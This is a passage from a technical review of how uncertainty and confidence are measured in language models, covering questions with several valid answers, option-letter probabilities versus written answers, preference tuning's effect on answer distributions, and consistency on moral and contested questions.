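Neither argument works once $p^*$ can be spread over more than one answer. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question on which the model gives each answer 50%. If experts are evenly divided and $p^*$ represents that division, the model has made no error. If "yes" is correct, the model's error is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The table also includes a model that gives "yes" 90%.

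| Model's distribution | True distribution | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |

The first two rows have the same model output and the same total, but the total is entirely error in one row and includes no error in the other. Raising the model's probability for "yes" from 50% to 90% reduces the error if "yes" is right, but increases it from zero to 0.51 if the two answers deserve equal weight. Someone who sees only the model's output cannot tell whether its greater certainty reduced the error.

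Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for every possible $p$. The error is zero if $p^* = p$, but at least $\log K$ for $K$ answers if $p^*$ puts all its probability on the answer that $p$ ranks least likely. Any score calculated from $p$ alone has the same value in both cases. Such scores include semantic entropy, agreement between samples and the token probabilities themselves, so a better formula for combining them would not help.

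Comparing several models has the same problem. The usual approach treats disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty, because well-informed models should converge. But if three answers are equally valid and each of three models puts all its probability on a different one, disagreement is at its maximum even though the average of the three distributions is exactly right. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found a pattern that fits this analysis. When a model's own uncertainty score was low, other models disagreed with it more on wrong answers than on right ones, which makes disagreement useful for catching confident mistakes. The difference was smaller on questions where the model's own score was high.

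The scores are ambiguous because a user rarely knows how divided $p^*$ is. Knowing this in advance would remove the ambiguity. For example, if researchers knew that $p^*$ was spread evenly over all the options, low entropy would become the warning sign and high entropy would be reassuring.

The proof does not cover verbalized confidence, which is not a function of $p$ and could in principle reflect whether a question has one answer or several. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

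### Testing the theory against Wikipedia counts

To measure epistemic error directly, researchers need a value for $p^*$ on questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated it from how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They took two existing sets of questions with multiple answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to request a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched for passages that mention both the subject and the answer, and used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. They found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives a $p^*$ of 35%, 36% and 29%. The resulting sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

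The researchers drew 30 answers per question from each model and calculated the model's KL divergence from $p^*$. They scored each uncertainty measure by how often it gave the higher value to whichever of two questions had the larger error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level. The figures below are for base models.

| Uncertainty measure | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
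| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer, Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Small network reading Gemma's internal activations | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Every measure was much worse on questions with several answers, and most were close to chance on MAQA*. Results were worse on MAQA* than on AmbigQA*, which fits the theory, since the average entropy of $p^*$ is 1.11 on MAQA* and 0.64 on AmbigQA*. On the most ambiguous questions, some measures even ranked errors backwards. The proof doesn't fully cover the last row, because internal activations could contain information that the answer distribution lacks, but in practice they added little.

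Semantic entropy did worse with larger models on MAQA*, scoring 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.52 for the 27-billion version, although on TriviaQA its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93. A small model often has learned none of the valid answers and produces varied guesses, so the spread of its answers still reflects a lack of knowledge. A large model has learned more of the valid answers, and more of its spread comes from variation among them.

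These results depend heavily on treating Wikipedia's proportions as the truth. Tomov and colleagues obtained similar rankings with counts from two other large text collections, so the choice of collection matters little. But how often texts mention fuel is a strange standard for how often a model should say "fuel". A model that answers "heat" every time is always correct, yet its error is about 1.9 because the researchers assign 1% to any valid answer that never appears in the samples. A model that gives the only correct answer to a trivia question a probability of 15% has the same error.

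This matters most for instruction-tuned models. Their answers collapsed to a single choice on most questions, including those with several valid answers, and their average error was considerably larger than that of the base models. The collapse is a failure if the goal is to represent the range of answers, but it does no harm to a user who wants only one component of the fire triangle.

The TriviaQA baseline also contains ambiguous questions, about 16% of the total according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026). The experiment did not test verbalized confidence, the only one of the three signals that the proof doesn't cover.

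### Three versions of the same question

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) did test verbalized confidence, and it used a more ordinary standard of error, counting an answer as right if it matched any valid answer. It also separated clear questions that have several answers from questions too vague to answer, since the two are easy to confuse.

The dataset contains 539 triplets of questions built from MAQA. In each triplet, one version has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, the instructions take a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup, and replace the names with "all three of those tournaments". OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the drafts, and graduate students checked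 and corrected them. Because the three versions share a subject, differences in results between them are less likely to come from the topic.

The researchers ran 16 uncertainty methods on five instruction-tuned models. They asked for verbalized confidence in a second message. They scored each method with the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A ratio of 1 means the method discards wrong answers as efficiently as possible, and 0 means it does no better than discarding at random.

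| Model | Sequence probability: one answer → several | Sampling consistency: one → several | Verbalized confidence: one → several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 → 0.585 | 0.490 → 0.479 | 0.427 → 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 → 0.461 | 0.519 → 0.424 | 0.437 → 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.539 → 0.550 | 0.467 → 0.498 | 0.572 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.707 → 0.206 | 0.682 → 0.290 | 0.764 → 0.076 |
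| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 → 0.284 | 0.395 → 0.237 | 0.855 → 0.295 |
| Average | 0.580 → 0.417 | 0.511 → 0.386 | 0.611 → 0.262 |

Although verbalized confidence could in principle have avoided this problem, it declined the most of the three signals, from the best on questions with one answer to the worst on questions with several. Its decline was also the most consistent, occurring in all five models.

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models, account for nearly nine-tenths of the average drop for both sequence probability and sampling consistency. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B barely changed. This agrees with the finding on Gemma that stronger models lose more, but the figures for the strongest models are based on few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions and 44 of the questions with several answers wrong, so a handful of items could change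 its ratios considerably.

Goloburda and colleagues attribute the drop in the probability-based scores to the model splitting its probability among the good answers. If a question has $N$ equally good answers, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of $1/N$, so the usual uncertainty score, $-\log p$, equals $\log N$. With six good answers the score is 1.79, the same as when the model assigns an answer a one-in-six chance of being the only right one. Agreement between samples falls for the same reason.

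Dilution would do less damage to the ranking if every question had the same number of valid answers, $N$. The scores of all the known answers would shift by the same amount, and wrong answers could still stand out. The ranking breaks down mainly when $N$ varies, because a good answer to a question with many valid answers can then score like a bad answer to a question with few. Spread could be interpreted if we knew how much to expect for each question.

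Vague questions lead to the opposite error. The models asked for clarification only 0% to 3.5% of the time. Otherwise they picked an interpretation and answered as if the question were clear, so their uncertainty scores were lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. When the researchers mixed these questions with the single-answer ones and counted any direct answer to a vague question as an error, the average ratio was 0.438 for sequence probability, 0.358 for sampling consistency and 0.422 for verbalized confidence. Verbalized confidence was the best of all 16 methods for Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that some models can detect vagueness when they reassess a question. For GPT-4.1, however, the ratio fell from 0.855 to 0.305.

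Many contested questions are both vague and open to more than one acceptable answer. Whether a four-day week raises output per worker depends partly on the industry and on whether hours per day stay the same, and people who agree on those details may still disagree about the answer. Vagueness would tend to make a model look too sure, while a range of acceptable answers would make it look too unsure, so the net effect on its confidence could be in either direction.

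### Adding correct answers one step at a time

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) controls the number of valid answers more precisely. Each of its 12,000 questions has one, two, four or six correct answers and follows a fixed template, such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers and leaves the wording almost unchanged.

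Two questions about painkillers illustrate the effect on sampled confidence. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples and is wrong in the other two. Asked for a drug to take for a headache, it says "ibuprofen" 12 times, "acetaminophen" 6 times and something wrong twice. The model is right 90% of the time on both questions, but agreement on "acetaminophen" is 90% for the first and 30% for the second.

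The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B in per cent. The token score is an average over the answer's tokens.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Sampling consistency | Token probability | Stated with the answer | Stated in a second message | Stated with several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 77.6 | 94.8 | 63.6 | 81.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 93.1 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
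| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 71.0 | 92.3 | 54.4 | 56.9 |

With more defensible answers, the questions became easier, but every confidence score fell. Sampling consistency went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Stated confidence fell only slightly and stayed above 92% throughout. Its excess over accuracy shrank from 47 points to 31 because accuracy rose, so the smaller gap is not evidence that stated confidence reflects the extra answers.

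The model's stated confidence dropped by 25 points when the prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each, probably because the model divided its confidence among guesses that were all correct, much as sampling does. A similar prompt from Tian and colleagues gave relatively good calibration on ordinary factual questions, so a format that improves calibration when there is one right answer can worsen it when there are several.

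Sampling consistency again fell more in larger models. Between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, it fell by 15.4 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 5.6 points in the 8B version. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave at least 10% probability to more distinct answers, especially on questions with many correct answers.

Sampling consistency still identified wrong answers fairly well. Its AUROC was 80.2% on questions with one correct answer and 75.3% on a mixture of all four types. The AUROC fell from 80.9% to 73.8% for token probability, and from 58.4% to 55.8% for the confidence stated with the answer. These losses are far smaller than the near-collapse that Tomov and colleagues measured. The models and questions differ, but the different definitions of error probably explain much of the gap. Sampling consistency can help identify acceptable answers even when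 it is almost useless for judging whether a model gives those answers in the right proportions.

### Attempts to allow for several answers

Some methods try to remove the effect of extra answers instead of measuring it. Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of looking at the most common one. If a model puts nearly all its probability on ibuprofen and acetaminophen, the total is high however the samples divide between them. If a model is guessing, it spreads its probability over many unlikely answers. Most of that probability is on answers that don't appear in 20 samples, so the total is lower. This method's AUROC on the full mixture was 76.7%, slightly better than the 75.3% for sampling consistency.

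This remedy has no obvious use on a yes-or-no question. "Yes" and "no" together receive almost all of the probability regardless of what the model has learned, so the total would always be close to 100%. Wang and colleagues inadvertently showed the effect of a constant total when they rescaled the probabilities of the sampled answers to sum to one and then added them all. Every question got the same score, so the AUROC was exactly 50%.

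One can also ask a model for all the answers at once. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the dataset behind two of these experiments, reports that entropy and agreement between samples still estimate a model's uncertainty well when questions have several answers. Tomov and colleagues point out that its models had to list every valid answer in one response, which would explain the apparent conflict with the later results. The complete list is the only correct response, so samples from a model that knows the answers should differ only in order and wording. For a contested question, the nearest equivalent is to ask for a verbalized distribution, but the model is then estimating what people think instead of judging which answer is right.

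Another approach is to detect whether a question has several answers and interpret the uncertainty score accordingly. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to predict ambiguity from a model's uncertainty scores and used its output to adjust their error predictions. With Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to as much as 0.513. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA for most models and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Some difficulty was to be expected given the non-identifiability proof, since the classifier had to infer ambiguity largely from scores that mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

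Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, measure ambiguity by comparing a model's interpretations of a question instead of its answers. They ask the model to list different ways of understanding the question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. They argue that comparing answers can hide ambiguity, because a model that knows little may give the same guess under every interpretation. It can also produce false positives, because small changes of wording can produce different answers to a question with only one interpretation. Their method detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that compare answers, with an average AUROC of 63.3% against 60.9%. They designed it for vague questions and set aside clear questions with several valid answers. It would therefore rate a clearly worded but disputed moral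 question as unambiguous.

### From several answers to real disputes

The questions in these experiments are factual, and their valid answers are compatible. Heat and fuel are both components of the fire triangle, so a model that alternates between them is right every time. But the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether eating meat is wrong contradict each other. A model that gives "yes" to half its users and "no" to the other half has not given two correct answers in the same sense, even if both are defensible.

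The closest this work comes to testing real disputes is a small dataset that Staliūnaitė and colleagues included, with yes-or-no questions on which published evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The dataset counts both answers as correct on the disputed questions, so every model scored 100% on them. Telling the error predictor which questions were disputed raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.968 for Qwen3 14B. We can learn almost nothing about confidence from that improvement, because confidence scores are meant to predict errors, and accepting both answers left no errors to predict on the disputed questions.

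The mathematics carries over to contested questions better than the measurements do, because it holds for any $p^*$, but someone still has to decide what $p^*$ represents. In the earlier example of the four-day week, the model gave "yes" a token probability of 60%. If $p^*$ is the share of economists who would say yes, and that share is also 60%, the epistemic error is zero. If $p^*$ represents the truth, the error is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$ when the answer is yes and $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ when it is no. Disagreement among economists counts as aleatoric uncertainty only on the first reading, since there is no aleatoric uncertainty when $p^*$ represents the truth.

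The appropriate reading depends on the kind of question. Surveys can supply the first kind of $p^*$ for questions of value, and human ratings can supply it for judgement calls. Wikipedia counts would be a poor substitute for either, since critics can mention an unpopular view more often than its supporters do. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models. Contested questions support this criticism, because the same disagreement can count as either type.

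Open research questions are similar to trivia in that $p^*$ puts all its probability on one answer, even if nobody knows which. If a model's samples on an unproved conjecture split evenly between "true" and "false", its error is certain to be large, at $\log 2$, and the first of the two guarantees applies in full. The guarantee for low spread requires the model's average loss on questions of that kind, which nobody can calculate while the questions remain open. A model that says "true" in every sample could therefore be entirely right or entirely wrong.

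## Token probabilities and repeated sampling on value-laden questions

The proof that spread is ambiguous assumes that a model's distribution over answers is known, but this distribution is hard to measure on moral and political questions. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities of option letters or from repeated samples. The letter with the highest probability may not match the answer the model then writes, and agreement between samples may disappear when the question is reworded. Both problems matter more on these questions than on trivia.

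### Reading an opinion from the option letters

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They called the question set OpinionQA. The prompt gives a question with lettered options and stops where the answer should begin. The researcher then reads the log probability $\ell_i$ of each letter as the next token and ignores every other token. Many questions offer "Refused" as the last option, and the method handles its letter, R, separately:

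$$D(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j \neq R} e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \text{refusal} = \frac{e^{\ell_R}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

In an invented example, a model gives A a probability of 30%, B 15%, C 5% and the refusal letter 10%. The other 40% goes to words such as "Sure" or "As". The method reports an opinion of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, with a refusal rate of 17%. If all four letters were a million times less likely, the method would report the same opinion, although the model would almost never begin its reply with one of them.

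Measuring confidence from the probabilities of a reply's first token requires the model to start with its answer. A base model that has learned to complete exam questions with a letter usually does this. Chat models often open with a pleasantry, restate the question or decline to answer, and they are especially likely to decline when the subject is sensitive.

### When the letters and the written answer disagree

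Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter to which a model gives the highest probability differs from the answer it writes. They asked six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, ten times each, with the options in a different order each time. A classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labelled replies identified the choice in the full text. The letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version.

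Refusals explain much, but not all, of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. The smaller model refused up to 51.4% of the questions, but its first-token probabilities still favoured some letter. The prompt could also bias which letter was favoured. When it included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the larger model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly.

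Mismatch also occurs on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where it was 51.4% for the smaller Llama 2 and 13.2% for the larger one. The comparison with OpinionQA is loose because the wording of the instruction also affected mismatch, but the larger model shows no sign of an extra problem with opinions. Reading the written answers also worked better on the exam questions. Wang and colleagues scored the smaller model at 41.0% from its written answers and 34.9% from its first-token choices.

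In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the order of the options and introduced typing errors. In models with high mismatch between written and first-token answers, the written answers were more stable. Where mismatch exceeded 50%, written answers were also less biased towards particular option positions than first-token answers, even after the researchers statistically corrected those first-token answers for that bias. In Mistral 7B, where mismatch was only 10.2%, the two were about equally stable. These tests used exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence for using written answers on opinion questions.

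Newer models still have the problem. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families play individual respondents in four political surveys, and compared eight ways of extracting the answers. They presented the options as full text or with index letters, in the original or reverse order, and measured how well the answers agreed across the four formats. The table gives this agreement as Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

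| How the answer is obtained | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities, only valid options allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Model must output one valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Verbalized distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, classified afterwards | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

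Written answers were much more stable in larger models, but ordinary first-token probabilities were not. Token-probability methods also produced more invalid answers, especially with models that reason before answering, even though Ahnert and colleagues read the token only after the reasoning had ended. They advise against using these methods to simulate survey answers. Their experiment does not show how stable the models' answers are when they aren't playing a respondent.

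Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one can hide the fact that the model gave those answers almost no probability. To detect this, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, first add up the raw probabilities and call the total the option mass. Their prompts quoted an exam question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five permitted numbers. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 put almost all its probability on "A", the answer to the quoted question, and about five parts in a trillion on the five numbers together, but rescaling still produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.62.

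A score can be useful even when the option mass is tiny. In the same study, the words "True" and "False" typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability in one widely used version of P(True). Rescaling the two against each other still gave an AUROC of 0.66 on exam questions and 0.86 on trivia. Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a score with low option mass is still useful, but opinion questions have no key, so they can't tell whether the rescaled letter probabilities mean anything.

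Researchers have to use repeated sampling with many commercial models because they can't get token probabilities from them. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, token probabilities were available for GPT-4o but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

### Why tuning on preferences concentrates probability

Correctly measured token probabilities can still be far more lopsided than the opinions of the people who helped to train the model. One reason lies in the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies and fit a reward function $r$ to their choices. They then train the model $\pi$ to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage:

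$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises departures from the reference model. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The reward function normally follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which a share $p$ of people preferring reply $y$ to reply $y'$ implies a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting the two together gives

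$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and note that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral reference model, an 80/20 split in people's preferences, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of about a million to 1, so the model gives the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time. A 60/40 split becomes 98/2, and a 55/45 split becomes 88/12. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

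The reference model matters most when opinion is nearly even. If it favoured the minority's reply by 9 to 1, the reply preferred by an 80% majority would still get over 99.99% of the probability, but the reply preferred by a 55% majority would get only 45%. Recovering the 55/45 split from the trained model's probabilities requires knowing both $\beta$ and the reference model.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because a single setting, $\beta$, controls both how closely the model stays to the reference model and how strongly varied output is rewarded. Their alternative gives variety its own weight. When that weight is 1, the majority answer's share of the model's output matches the share of people who prefer it, apart from the influence of the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal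 of maximising average reward. If one answer earns 1.00 and another 0.99, always giving the first produces the highest average. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a small $\beta$ leaves little to counteract that goal.

The formula describes the end point of an idealised training run. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that whether this end point is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers chosen for comparison. Human raters compare whole replies rather than voting on policies. If most of them prefer a reply that sets out both sides, training will make the model more likely to write one.

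Experiments support the claim that tuning concentrates probability, but not the claim that preference tuning is solely responsible. Jang and colleagues asked successive versions of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish every training stage, to draw answers from stated distributions. The total variation distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training to imitate example replies, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The imitation stage uses no preferences, yet it increased the distance almost as much as DPO did. In another family, Qwen 2.5, further training on text without instructions did not worsen the match. When they gradually added that family's instruction-tuning changes to the base model's weights, the average probability of the model's most probable answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

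Tuning can also make a model give nearly all the probability to one first token, even when starting differently would hardly affect its success. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on maths problems, the tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 (31B) gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. The model solved about as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with less likely tokens.

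### "Certain but not probable" outputs

A high token probability need not match an outcome's true odds. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about games of chance, asking only for the result. Each prompt had a plain version and one that specified a fair or random choice. Every answer was a valid outcome, but the token probabilities were far from the true odds. The table gives the average token probability of the models' answers over five runs with the "fair" or "random" wording.

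| Task | True probability of each outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Play rock, paper, scissors | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.978 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" and "4" in every run. Asking for a fair or random choice often helped GPT-4.1, but it raised DeepSeek-Chat's certainty in its die roll from 0.3 to 0.593 and in its card from 0.6 to 0.994. Toney-Wails and Wails found that both models' explanations gave the correct odds.

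The model is almost sure to produce these outputs, but the outcomes they name are much less likely. A reader wouldn't take the 99.9% on "heads" for an opinion about coins. A 99.9% probability on "oppose" in a question about the death penalty could have the same origin, and the number alone can't rule that out. In games of chance, a user can compare the number with known odds, but the death penalty question has no such odds.

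### Resampling, rewording and asking a related question

Repeated samples of one prompt cannot reveal sensitivity to phrasing, so researchers also vary the wording or the order of the options. Asking a related question tests whether the model's answers are consistent, although a person with a considered view may reasonably answer two related questions differently.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) separated the variation in a model's answers to one wording of a question from the variation between wordings. Its MoralChoice survey has 687 clear and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In the clear scenarios, most human annotators agreed that one action was preferable, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In the ambiguous ones, neither action was clearly better. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant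 pain asks her child to help her die.

The survey was given to 28 models, with each question in six forms. These came from three templates, each presenting the two actions in both orders. One template asked the model to choose a letter, another to repeat the preferred action, and the third to say whether it preferred one action to the other. Each model answered every form ten times for ambiguous scenarios and five times for clear ones, at temperature 1, and each reply was matched to an action using rules.

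If $p_z$ is the distribution over actions for question form $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all forms in the set $Z$, the total entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} H(p_z)}_{\text{within a wording}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{between wordings}}.$$

Resampling can reveal only the first part. The three invented models below, with entropy in bits, show how much it can miss.

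| Answers to the six forms | Agreement when resampling one form | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% "refuse" and 50% "assist" in every form | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always "refuse" in three forms, always "assist" in three | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% "refuse" and 20% "assist" in every form | 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

The second model looks perfectly confident to anybody who repeats one prompt, yet over all six forms it is as divided as the first.

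In the clear scenarios, most of the 28 models strongly favoured the commonsense action. The exceptions were the smallest models. Small OpenAI models were certain within each question form but changed their answers between forms, while small models from Google and the research group BigScience were uncertain within each form as well. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were highly uncertain. The seven exceptions, which included GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, had an average total entropy of 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of about 80/20 between the two actions.

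GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also tended to favour the same actions in the ambiguous scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that safety training on human preferences gave these models a preference that carried over to ambiguous cases. The open models, which had mostly learned from academic tasks without such training, remained uncertain. This explanation fits the mathematics of RLHF, but the study could not test it directly because it didn't compare the same model before and after preference training. The confident models also tended to be the largest in their families.

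Resampling an unchanged prompt at ordinary temperatures can miss most of the variation that rewording reveals. In a later experiment, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a persona description and a survey question, and ran each of 100 such combinations 50 times. In 57% of them, the answer was the same every time. Changing the option order, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt raised the entropy of the answers by 0.417 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Changing only spaces, punctuation and an introductory phrase raised it by 0.003 nats, and using a temperature of 1.5 raised it by 0.069 nats.

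Resampling gives some indication of how robust a model's verdict is. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested several models on personal conflicts posted on Reddit. When shown the same text again, the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Superficial rewording changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Cases with less consistent repeated answers were also more likely to flip when the text changed, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. Even so, in 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict held under superficial changes but flipped with the point of view. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since who is telling the story is also information.

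Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of the options. In *ABHBench* (2026), most models showed no significant order effects. The exceptions were OpenAI's reasoning models o3 (9.6% of scenarios) and o3-mini (8.9%). All the models were more stable on moral choices than on others. But a moral choice can be easy, so this doesn't show that models are stable on contested questions.

### Controversial and uncontroversial topics

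*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) extended the comparison to related questions. GPT-4 generated more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and labelled the topics as controversial or uncontroversial. Human annotators broadly agreed with the labels. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured how far the option-letter probabilities differed across paraphrases of a question, across questions on the same topic, and across translations. They also compared the models' multiple-choice answers with the positions the models took in longer texts.

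Large models were fairly consistent on all these measures, and at least as consistent as human participants on paraphrases and related questions. Chat models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3 (70B) was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap between the two, at about 17%.

Part of that gap may come from how the questions were worded. In the English questions about the United States, "yes" expressed support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but 65% of the controversial ones. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore look consistent on national parks and inconsistent on euthanasia, even if its views on both were equally settled.

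The table shows how inconsistent answers are across related questions on controversial US topics. A score of zero means the answers are identical, and the maximum average for two-option questions is about 0.46.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 chat model | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

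The chat model gave almost identical answers on women's rights and very different ones on euthanasia, while the base model differed little between topics. The measure is sensitive to how concentrated the probabilities are, so this result does not by itself show that tuning makes a model's values less coherent. If a model moves from 60% "yes" on one question to 40% on the next, its preferred answer changes, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03 bits. A move from 99% to 1% also changes the preferred answer, but gives a divergence of 0.92 bits. A base model with flat probabilities can therefore score well without steadily favouring any position, and tuning can worsen the score just by making each answer more certain. This problem affects the human scores even more, because participants gave a single answer to each question, which the measure treats as a probability of 100%.

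### A stable view or a fixed answer

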